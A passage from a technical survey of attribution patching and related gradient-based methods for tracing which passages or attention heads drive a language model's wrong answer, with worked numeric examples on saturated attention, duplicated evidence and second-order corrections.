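- **Averaging over groups of tokens.** *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) sorts tokens into 11 groups, such as the first token of the subject or the last token of the object, and averages the effects within each group.

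Pairing unrelated tokens in order makes the individual scores hard to interpret. If "1936" gets a high score because it was paired with "the", a different replacement could give it a different score. The sum over the passage is more meaningful because it estimates the effect of replacing the whole passage, but adding up many changes introduces errors.

Patching the last position avoids the alignment problem but cannot show which passage the information came from. To trace the source, Basu and colleagues found a head that mattered at the last position, then used its attention to locate the text. Grouping tokens makes it easier to combine results from many questions. So do the labelled spans that Haklay and colleagues use, in which "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. But for any one question, each activation still needs a counterpart to subtract.

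### Which run supplies the gradient

The gradient can come from either run, and the choice changes both the estimate and its meaning. A gradient from the failing run estimates which activations would weaken the wrong answer if values from the partner run replaced them. A gradient from the partner run estimates which activations from the failing run would introduce the error if patched in. These correspond, respectively, to the tests of necessity and sufficiency in ordinary patching.

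The estimates can differ even when the true effect is the same in both directions. When B's attention score equals the filler's, B's weight is 0.2 and the head's output is −1.6, so the slope of the output with respect to B's score is 0.2 × (4 + 1.6) = 1.12.

| Source of the gradient | Slope | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1.68 | 3.01 | 2.8 |
| Partner run | 1.12 | 2.01 | 2.8 |

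In a full model, the true effects of corrupting and restoring a component can also differ, because the surrounding activations are different. When van Dort and Heuss studied citations, corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head in a corrupted run typically recovered only 10% to 30%. They suggest that the model cites only when several conditions hold, so restoring one is not enough even though breaking any one stops it from citing.

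Papers usually call the two runs "clean" and "corrupted", but they differ in which run they use to compute the gradient. Nanda's main version uses the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues use the clean run, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Evidence from conflicting passages

Few studies have applied attribution patching to retrieved or conflicting text. van Dort and Heuss, Basu and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all used true patching instead. Niu and colleagues found the attention heads that cause distraction by training a mask that switches heads off.

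The closest application is *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models answer when a false statement in the prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. A typical prompt stated that Russia's capital was Tokyo, then repeated the sentence and stopped just before the city's name. The partner prompt replaced "Tokyo" with "Moscow". The target score was the logit of the false answer minus the logit of the learned one. The researchers tested a base model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and its instruction-tuned version from each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

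They scored heads with a first-order estimate, and scored between 87,000 and 390,000 edges per model using EAP-IG with five steps. Both answers had to be single tokens, which reduced 2,146 facts to 764 for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. This removed all the questions about authors and company founders, and most of the remaining questions were about which sport an athlete plays.

Intervention experiments supported the head scores. Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favored the prompt's answer with their average values. The share of prompts on which the base models followed the false statement fell by 31 percentage points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

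The edge scores are harder to assess. Among the 50 highest-scoring edges, the overlap between base and tuned models (shared edges divided by all edges on either list) was 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma. The overlap also varied with the number of edges compared. For Qwen, it was 0.67 with 10 edges and 0.35 with 1,000. Pandere and colleagues did not test the edges by intervention.

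They also wrote a longer version of each prompt, in which a short passage repeated the false claim and added made-up evidence. This version is closer to retrieved text, but they could not run EAP-IG on it because their software could align only one continuous stretch of changes, and each passage repeated the false answer three to five times. The two prompts still had equal lengths, since every swap replaced one token with one token.

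That gap matters because the tuned models followed the false one-sentence claim on 22% to 37% of prompts, but followed the longer passage on 88% to 99%. The edge results for those models therefore come mostly from cases where they didn't follow the context, whereas an engineer tracing an error to a near-miss passage needs to know what happens when the model follows it. Pandere and colleagues also placed a single false claim in each prompt, so their experiment doesn't test whether attribution patching can identify the responsible passage among several.

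## Saturated attention and duplicated evidence

A token can determine an answer and still have almost no gradient. One cause is saturation, where small changes no longer affect the output but a large change would. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists every purely local method, including gradient times input and single-step integrated gradients, as vulnerable to saturation. Another cause is that the context contains the same evidence twice. Deleting either copy alone also changes little, so testing passages one at a time is as misleading as the gradient.

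### When one token takes nearly all the attention

Suppose the head in the bridge example gives 98% of its attention to the year in passage B, 1% to the year in passage A and 1% to the filler. The values are still +4, −4 and 0, so the target score is

0.98 × 4 + 0.01 × (−4) + 0.01 × 0 = 3.88

The model now assigns 1936 about 48 times the probability of 1932. Deleting B splits the attention equally between A's year and the filler, and the score falls to −2.

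| Item | Weight | Gradient at its attention score | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's year (1936) | 0.98 | 0.118 | 5.88 |
| A's year (1932) | 0.01 | −0.079 | −0.08 |
| Filler | 0.01 | −0.039 | −0.04 |

Deleting B has fifty times the effect estimated from its gradient, while the estimates for the other two items are almost exactly right. B's year matters 1.5 times as much as A's when measured by gradient size, but 74 times as much when measured by deletion.

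The factor of fifty follows from the softmax. As before, let a be a token's weight, v its value and m the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is av + (1 − a)m. When the token's attention score rises slightly, its weight rises at a rate of a(1 − a) and m stays the same, so

gradient at the attention score = a(1 − a)(v − m)

As shown earlier, the effect of deletion is a(v − m), which is 1/(1 − a) times the gradient. This factor is 2.5 for a weight of 0.6, 50 for a weight of 0.98 and 1,000 for a weight of 0.999. The more a head relies on one token, the more the gradient understates that token's effect. As the weight approaches 1, the gradients for all the other attention scores also vanish, which *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats as a problem for training.

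Attribution patching has the same problem. Suppose the partner prompt lowers B's attention score to match the filler's. B's score starts 4.585 higher, which gives B 98 times the filler's weight, since the exponential of 4.585 is 98. Lowering it gives all three items a weight of one third, which takes the target score from 3.88 to 0.

| Source of the gradient | Slope | Estimated effect | True effect |
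|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.118 | 0.54 | 3.88 |
| Altered run | 1.333 | 6.11 | 3.88 |

The curve is flat at the original run and steep at the altered run, so the gradient estimate is far too low at the first and far too high at the second. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced steps between the two runs gives an estimate of 3.28.

### Why gradients through the values survive

B's year also affects the output through its value, which bypasses the softmax. The slope with respect to the value is the weight, 0.98, so gradient times input at the value is 0.98 × 4 = 3.92. Attention times gradient is also 3.92, because it uses the slope with respect to the weight, after the softmax. Both are below the 5.88 for deletion because they compare B's value with zero, but they clearly identify B as the main influence.

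The correction described earlier for attention times gradient divides by 1 − a, which is 0.02 here. It would recover the full 5.88 but would also multiply any error by fifty.

The gradient at a token's embedding combines the paths through the value and the attention score, so a year that carries its own evidence will usually keep a substantial gradient even when the head is saturated. A token that only directs attention gets almost no credit in that case. For example, the word "opened" in the question may be why the head attends to opening dates, but it affects this head only through the attention scores.

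### The same evidence twice

If the search system returns two copies of passage B, and the head gives each copy's year a weight of 0.49, the target score is still 3.88.

| Change | New target score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one copy | 3.76 | 0.12 |
| Delete both copies | −2.0 | 5.88 |

When one copy is deleted, the softmax gives most of its attention to the other, which has the same value. The gradient at each copy's attention score is 0.059, about half the effect of deleting that copy, so it is a fair estimate of a single deletion here. But deleting only one copy at a time makes it look as if neither matters.

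Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, named this effect "attention self-repair". They write the gradient in a form that covers both duplication and saturation:

gradient at the score of token j = weight of j × sum over other tokens k of (weight of k × (slope of j − slope of k))

The slopes are the derivatives of the target score with respect to the attention weights. The sum is small when one token has nearly all the weight, because every other weight is small, and also when two copies share the weight, because their slopes are equal and cancel. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), which concerns image generators, proves that in the limiting case where all the values are identical, the gradient through the attention scores is exactly zero, although gradient can still flow through the values.

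Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in language models by checking the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The counts depend on their choice of thresholds and describe positions inside heads, not whole passages that repeat a claim.

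Retrieval is likely to return repeated claims, because a search system picks passages that resemble the question, and such passages often resemble each other. If a popular web page gives the wrong year, the results may include several pages that copied it. Leave-one-out ablation would then find that each page has little effect. Deleting pages in pairs helps when there are two copies, but can still miss the effect when there are three. If three copies of B shared the 98%, deleting any two would still leave a score of 3.65. The model's memory can act as another copy, a problem with deletion that Abbas and colleagues warned about.

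With five passages, an engineer can delete every combination in 31 runs. When there are more passages, it makes sense to group those that give the same date and delete each group. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result in favor of grouping: no method that scores features individually can faithfully explain polynomial functions of correlated inputs.

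If individual scores are necessary, one option is the Shapley value, which averages a token's effect over different sets of other tokens. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses it for context attribution. With everything else left in place, deleting one copy of B has an effect of 0.12, and then deleting the other has an effect of 5.76. Averaging over both orders gives each copy 2.94. Integrated gradients gives the same result if both copies fade in together, because it splits the total of 5.88 equally between identical inputs.

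Both 0.12 and 2.94 are correct. As 0.12 predicts, removing one bad page from the search index will not fix the answer, but 2.94 shows that the page belongs to a group that did cause it.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, a version of attribution patching that corrects for saturated attention. As in the method of Haklay and colleagues, the correction calculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. It applies to queries and keys, and has three steps:

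1. Run the model on both prompts and store the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. Put one query or key from the partner run into the original run and recompute the attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient at that weight, and add up the results.

In the saturated example, B's weight falls from 0.98 to 0.333, and the weights of A's year and the filler rise from 0.01 to 0.333. The slopes are 4, −4 and 0, so the estimate is

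(0.98 − 0.333) × 4 + (0.01 − 0.333) × (−4) = 3.88

This is exactly right because the target is linear in the weights. In a full model, the later layers would still introduce errors. A naive computation of step 2 would take time proportional to the cube of the context length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method whose running time grows with the square, as attention's does. The whole correction takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

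On Pythia-12B, it removed most cases where attribution patching had missed an important attention component. Many of the missed components were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation.

AtP* doesn't solve duplication and isn't designed to. If the partner prompt lowers the attention score of only one copy of B, the true effect is 0.11, which AtP* would correctly report.

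### Cancellation between paths

A gradient-based estimate can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose an attention head directly adds 3.0 to the target score but also causes a later layer to subtract 2.5. Its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 20%, the estimate becomes 3.0 − 3.0 = 0.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, the other part of AtP*. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. When it blocks the layer that subtracts 2.5, the direct effect of 3.0 becomes visible. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment for the blocked layer:

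GradDrop score = (1/(L − 1)) × sum over the L layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|

A model with 32 layers needs 32 backward passes, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so an engineer would have to patch a component to find out whether it pushed the model towards the wrong answer or away from it.

On one prompt, GradDrop ranked the three most important neurons that the ordinary method had missed much higher. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which suggests that indirect effects cancelled most of it. The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to depend on the prompt. Someone diagnosing a single wrong answer has only one prompt, so GradDrop may be worth the extra computation in that case.

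Neither correction is guaranteed to catch everything important, so Kramár and colleagues also suggest a check. They set aside the highest-scoring components, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to put an upper limit on the largest single effect that remains. The statistics assume that effects roughly add up, but duplicated evidence breaks that assumption.

### Changing the softmax gradient

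Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to address duplication. Its scores are meant to reflect what would happen if several interacting attention scores changed together. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged and makes three changes to the backward pass.

GIM flattens the attention weights by dividing the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputing the softmax before calculating its gradient. With two copies of B, the weights used in the backward pass become 0.44 for each copy and 0.06 each for A's year and the filler. A's year and the filler now have enough weight for their different slopes to affect the gradient, which rises from 0.059 to 0.33 at each copy's score, leaving aside a constant factor that depends on the temperature. The same change raises the gradient for a single B with 98% of the attention from 0.118 to 0.84.

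GIM holds the normalisation scale fixed, which leaves out one form of compensation. Removing one component shrinks the total activation at a position, so normalisation enlarges the others and partly makes up for the loss.

**It halves the gradient at products.** If an input x feeds both a query and a key, a first-order estimate counts its effect twice. In an example from Edin and colleagues, x is 3, the query is 4x and the key is 5x. Setting x to zero reduces their product from 180 to 0, but gradient times input predicts a fall of 360.

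On a benchmark that measures how well the highest-scoring edges preserve a model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally. GIM's advantage over EAP-IG may therefore come mainly from better separating positive from negative effects.

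Edin and colleagues also tested token scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with a supporting text. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, comprehensiveness was 0.72 with GIM, 0.52 with integrated gradients and 0.45 with gradient times input. They then removed one of GIM's changes at a time:

| Model | Full GIM | Without flattening | Without fixed normalisation | Without halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
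| Gemma 2 2B | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Flattening, the only one of GIM's three changes aimed at attention self-repair, made the least difference on BoolQ. It helped more on some other datasets, but most of GIM's advantage in scoring tokens seems to come from the other two changes. These results provide little information about repeated passages, because the BoolQ test didn't include deliberately duplicated evidence.

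Edin and colleagues themselves question whether the joint effect is always the right target. GIM assumes that any change to the input would alter all the interacting attention scores, and they call this assumption naive. An engineer who wants to know the effect of removing just one copy of B should not use a score designed for removing both. For the same reason, GIM's scores may not match the results of patching one head at a time.

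### Choosing a different path

Averaging gradients along a path helps only if enough of the steps fall where the output is changing. In the saturated example, the 40% of the path nearest the original prompt accounts for only 14% of the change in the target score, so two of the five steps contribute little. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a real model, where the gradient for one edge in a task about names stayed near zero along the first and last fifths of the straight path that EAP-IG uses.

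EAP-GP chooses its path as it goes. It starts at the original activation and measures how far the model's output is from the output with the partner's activation. It then steps in the direction that reduces this distance fastest, and repeats. The score is the average gradient at the points it visits, multiplied by the difference between the original and partner activations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with three sizes of GPT-2. The sets of edges it selected preserved the models' behavior better than those from earlier gradient methods, by up to 17.7%. But each step depends on the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel as they can on a straight line. The scores also lose completeness, because the formula multiplies gradients from a winding path by a straight-line difference.

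A better path might still not reveal duplicated evidence. If only one copy of B changes between the two prompts, the model still attends to the other copy along the whole path, so the total change to explain is only about 0.1.

### Replacing the backward rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. In a linear layer, each input gets a share proportional to its contribution, and the shares add up to the amount the layer received. Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies weights by values and uses a softmax.

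Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed such rules, partly because gradients in deep models are noisy. AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax:

relevance of score j = score j × (relevance of weight j − weight j × total relevance of all weights)

In the saturated example, AttnLRP splits B's contribution of 3.92 equally between its value and its weight, giving each 1.96. With the filler's attention score set to 0, the softmax rule assigns B's score a relevance of 4.585 × (1.96 − 0.98 × 1.94) = 0.27, exactly half of the poor first-order estimate of 0.54. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rule is equivalent to gradient times input for the softmax. AttnLRP still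 identifies B, but only because half the relevance goes through the value.

An earlier set of rules, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In a single head this is the same as attention times gradient, so B's year gets 3.92. Two copies of B would get 1.96 each. But tokens that matter only by directing attention, such as "opened" in the question, get no relevance from that head.

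You et al. compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out ablation on BERT, using an attention mask to hide one token at a time. On SST's short film-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB's longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. The ranking on SST partly reversed when they removed tokens cumulatively, with AttnLRP scoring 0.83 and CP-LRP 0.79, so which method is better depends on the intervention.

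AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of a calculation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) brought relevance propagation into attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the original and partner activations by an LRP coefficient instead of the gradient, and takes the same number of passes as attribution patching. Like CP-LRP, it holds the attention weights constant, and it also holds the normalisation scale constant.

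RelP was compared with true patching on 100 pairs of short sentences about who gave an object to whom. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, which process each position separately, the correlation with true patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the other models tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters. But RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it leaves out the effect of the saturated path through them. In the bridge example, if the partner prompt changed only B's attention score, RelP would estimate an effect of zero, while the true effect is 3.88.

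### How long the test prompts were

The evidence for these repairs comes mostly from prompts much shorter than a retrieved context. The three individual prompt pairs that Kramár and colleagues used had at most 16 tokens. They suspect their method would be less accurate for patching whole layers, and they leave faster ways to patch whole layers on long contexts to future work. The tests of RelP used single sentences, and those of EAP-GP used short tasks.

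GIM's tests were closer to retrieval, with evidence supplied alongside questions and claims. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) tested their version of LRP on SQuADv2, in which a model answers a question from a passage. They report top-1 attribution accuracy of 93.7% for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. Each question comes with a single passage, so no other passage can repeat or contradict the evidence.

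Relevance propagation has the best evidence of being practical for longer contexts, since Tan and colleagues used it to study failures on realistic benchmarks. Checking a method's scores on long prompts is harder than computing them. A direct test of duplication would add copies of a near-miss passage to a long context, delete them one at a time and all together, and compare the effects of both kinds of deletion with the scores.

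## How large the first-order error is and how it is corrected

A first-order estimate is exact if the target score changes linearly between the original run and the partner run. In practice, the change is usually nonlinear. A second backward pass can measure the curvature at the starting point, which helps correct the estimate and flag when it is unreliable.

### Slope, curvature and remainder

Let F be the target score, a an activation in the original run, and δ the change that turns it into the partner run's activation. A Taylor expansion splits the true effect of the patch into three terms:

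F(a + δ) − F(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The attribution patching estimate is the first-order term, g·δ, which is the gradient times the change. In the curvature term, H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying H by δ on both sides gives one number for how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder arises because the curvature also changes along the way.

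Doubling the edit δ doubles the first-order term, quadruples the curvature term, and multiplies the remainder by roughly eight. The effects of large edits are therefore much harder to estimate than those of small ones.

In the saturated bridge example, B's year has 98% of the attention, and the partner prompt lowers its attention score by 4.585. The slope is 0.118. For a softmax, the second derivative is the slope times (1 − 2 × the token's weight), or 0.118 × (−0.96) = −0.113. The change is the partner run's value minus the original run's, so a negative change means the target score falls.

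| Term | Calculation | Value | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.118 × (−4.585) | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Curvature | ½ × (−0.113) × 4.585² | −1.19 | −1.73 |
| Remainder | true effect minus the other two | −2.15 | −3.88 |

The curvature term more than triples the estimate, but the total is still less than half the true fall.

### Errors of size, sign and rank

Suppose three passages have true effects of 4, 2 and −1, where positive effects push the model towards the wrong answer. Estimates of 2, 1 and −0.5 are half the right size, but they rank the passages correctly, so an engineer would still check the right one first. Estimates of 1, 2 and −1 are exact for the second and third passages but wrongly rank the second above the first. An estimate of +1 for the third passage would be worse still, because the engineer might remove text that was pushing the model away from the wrong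 answer.

In an early comparison from 2023, Syed and colleagues checked the estimated effects of edges against their true effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates gave a usable ranking but had large errors in size. A straight line through the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R-squared = 0.27). From the line's slope of 0.531, they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

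The low slope reflects scatter rather than a uniform doubling. For a least-squares line, the slope divided by the correlation is the ratio of the two spreads. Here that is 0.531 ÷ √0.27, or about 1.02, so the estimates were about as spread out as the true effects. The method did overestimate the most extreme edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activations for those edges towards the partner's values, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

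Even so, the highest-scoring edges matched circuits (sets of components that perform a task) that researchers had already identified. On two of three tasks, they matched better than the edges chosen by ACDC, an automated method that uses true patching.

### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched component itself. For neurons in feed-forward layers, they compared the curvature of the activation function, the fixed curve that turns a neuron's input into its output, with the curvature of the whole calculation from that input to the target score. The whole calculation's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature left errors above 750%, worse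 than no correction.

This test is weaker than it looks because the local correction, ½f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z is the neuron's input, omits the slope of the target score with respect to the neuron's output. The correction would therefore have the wrong scale even if all the curvature were local.

In Pythia-410M, they also measured a median error of 35.2% when they patched neurons just before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them just after it. Only the activation function lies between those two points, which suggests that the local share of the error is large.

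For attention heads, the claim follows almost directly from where Zhang and Wang patched. They patched each head's output, which comes after its softmax, so any error must arise later in the network. A patch to the attention score, as in the bridge example, comes before the head's softmax, so the softmax can contribute to the error. Recomputing that softmax exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, removes the whole error in the example.

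### The second-order correction

The correction adds the curvature term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The full table H would be enormous, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. A first backward pass gives g. The dot product of g and δ is a single number, and a second backward pass through that calculation gives Hδ. In three small models, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

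The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps, recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each step, and adds up the results:

corrected estimate = Σₖ [gₖ·(δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀHₖ(δ/K)]

For a smooth target score, the upper limit on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K. In the saturated bridge example, where the true value is −3.88, five steps give −3.94 with the curvature terms and −3.28 without them.

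The correction takes less computation than true patching only if one calculation can serve every component. Zhang and Wang describe a single Hessian-vector product in which all the activations change together, and they take each component's correction from it. However, that product also includes interactions between components, which are absent when only one component changes. Calculating each component's own curvature separately takes two backward passes per component, which is more computation than a true patch.

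The main rival to the researchers' method, integrated gradients along a separate path for each attention head, also takes more computation than exact patching. With ten steps, it needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers rule it out at that scale as too slow. Patching all 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes and gives exact answers.

### Results by model and task

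Zhang and Wang tested the correction on three kinds of short prompt. In the name-swap task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the partner prompt changes a name. In the year task, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. In the third task, it completes a fact. For the year and fact tasks, the partner prompt has a random token in one position.

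They averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, then divided that average by the range of true effects. The table gives the results in percent for the 13 combinations of model and task with complete data.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
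| Name swap | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Name swap | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 24.8 |
| Name swap | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Name swap | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 39.7 |
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 75.1 |
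| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 63.3 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |

The correction works much better on name swaps than on facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on name swaps, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on facts. This is discouraging for retrieval, where most answers are facts, although these prompts tested facts the model had learned in training.

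More steps would probably not remove the remaining error. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients left an error of 40.6%, and the five-step correction left 40.7%. Both methods should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller. Since their errors are nearly equal, the target score may change abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the reference patches may differ in some way other than curvature.

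For name swaps in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the change being too large to estimate from the slope and curvature at the starting point. The saturated bridge example behaves the same way if the gradient comes from the partner run. The slope there gives an estimated rise of 6.11, and the curvature term adds 4.67, for a total of 10.78. The true rise is 3.88. The estimate is too high because the curve is still getting steeper at the partner run and flattens later. Taking five steps gives an estimate of 3.98.

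The correction changed the rankings of heads much less than the sizes of their estimated effects. Before correction, Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated and true order of all heads was 0.35 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. One correction step changed it by at most 0.015. The improvements were mostly in which heads made a short list of the top ones. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On the year task, five steps raised the overlap between GPT-2's estimated and true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

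GIM increased the error in 12 of the 13 rows, despite its good results at choosing sets of edges. It is designed for joint changes, while the table concerns patching one head at a time. When Zhang and Wang measured the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M instead of the five most important ones, GIM reduced it from 4.4% to 2.6%, and the one-step correction reduced it to 1.0%.

### The reliability score

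The same two terms give a warning that needs no true patch:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| ÷ |g·δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. Curvature hardly matters when the score is near 0, but when it is near 1, the curvature term is about as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it.

In the saturated bridge example, the score is 1.19 ÷ 0.54, or about 2.2. This is a clear warning, although the true error is larger, at about 6.2 times the estimate. The score stays high even under extreme saturation, because the slope and the curvature shrink together. The score can't detect duplicated evidence, because the estimate for a single copy can be accurate.

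On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. About a third of the flagged components had errors that large. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

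They recommend correcting only the flagged components, and report that a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But calculating the score already requires the curvature term, so adding that term to every estimate takes no further computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components need several steps or a true patch.

Nearly all of these tests changed a single token, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. In one small check, Zhang and Wang swapped the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", which can change several tokens. The one-step correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. They did not test replacing a 100-token passage, which would change far more activations at once and probably leave a larger remainder.

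### Taking the gradient halfway

A gradient taken halfway between the two runs is often more accurate than one taken at either end. If the curvature is constant, it is exact. In the unsaturated bridge example, B's attention score falls from 1.79 to 0, and the target score falls by 2.8:

| Where the gradient comes from | Estimated fall | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 3.01 | +0.21 |
| Partner run | 2.01 | −0.79 |
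| Average of the two runs | 2.51 | −0.29 |
| Halfway point | 2.95 | +0.15 |

The halfway estimate's error is about half as large as the average's and has the opposite sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that this pattern holds for small changes when a dataset contains every pair of prompts in both directions. In their tests on 13 models, the errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and their median ratio was −0.52. In the bridge example, the ratio is −0.53. Because the signs are opposite, a weighted average of the two estimates can cancel most of the error. Two thirds of the halfway estimate (2.95) plus one third of the average (2.51) gives 2.80.

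Tanyel and Ayvaz made these measurements at the last state before the output, where only a normalisation and the conversion to logits remain. First-order estimates were already good there, with median errors of 0.05% to 3.8% per model. Larger changes can break the pattern, as in the saturated bridge example, where the average of the two ends gives 3.33 and the halfway gradient gives 3.85, both below the true 3.88. A halfway gradient for one activation deep in the network needs its own forward and backward pass, while a true patch needs only a forward pass.

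Their analysis also explains an apparent error in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a whole activation. Some methods instead learn which part of the activation to patch, and that part often has a larger effect than the whole. At the last state, one such method produced median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times those of the whole activation, depending on the model. Attribution patching should not be expected to match these larger effects.

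### Learning the error from a few true patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimate the error directly instead of calculating curvature. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the finding that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
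2. Patch a small sample of components, spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest.
3. Add the median error in the sample to every estimate that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

Suppose five sampled neurons have true effects that differ from their estimates by −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.50. The median difference is −0.03, so the method subtracts 0.03 from the other neurons' estimates. The mean difference is −0.124 because of the one extreme neuron, so subtracting 0.124 instead would make most estimates worse.

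With 256 true patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had a lower average error than a method that used the same running time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The error was 17% lower on name swaps, 26% lower on facts and 20% lower on verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower. The sample used for the median error has to be representative. When the researchers took the median from the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

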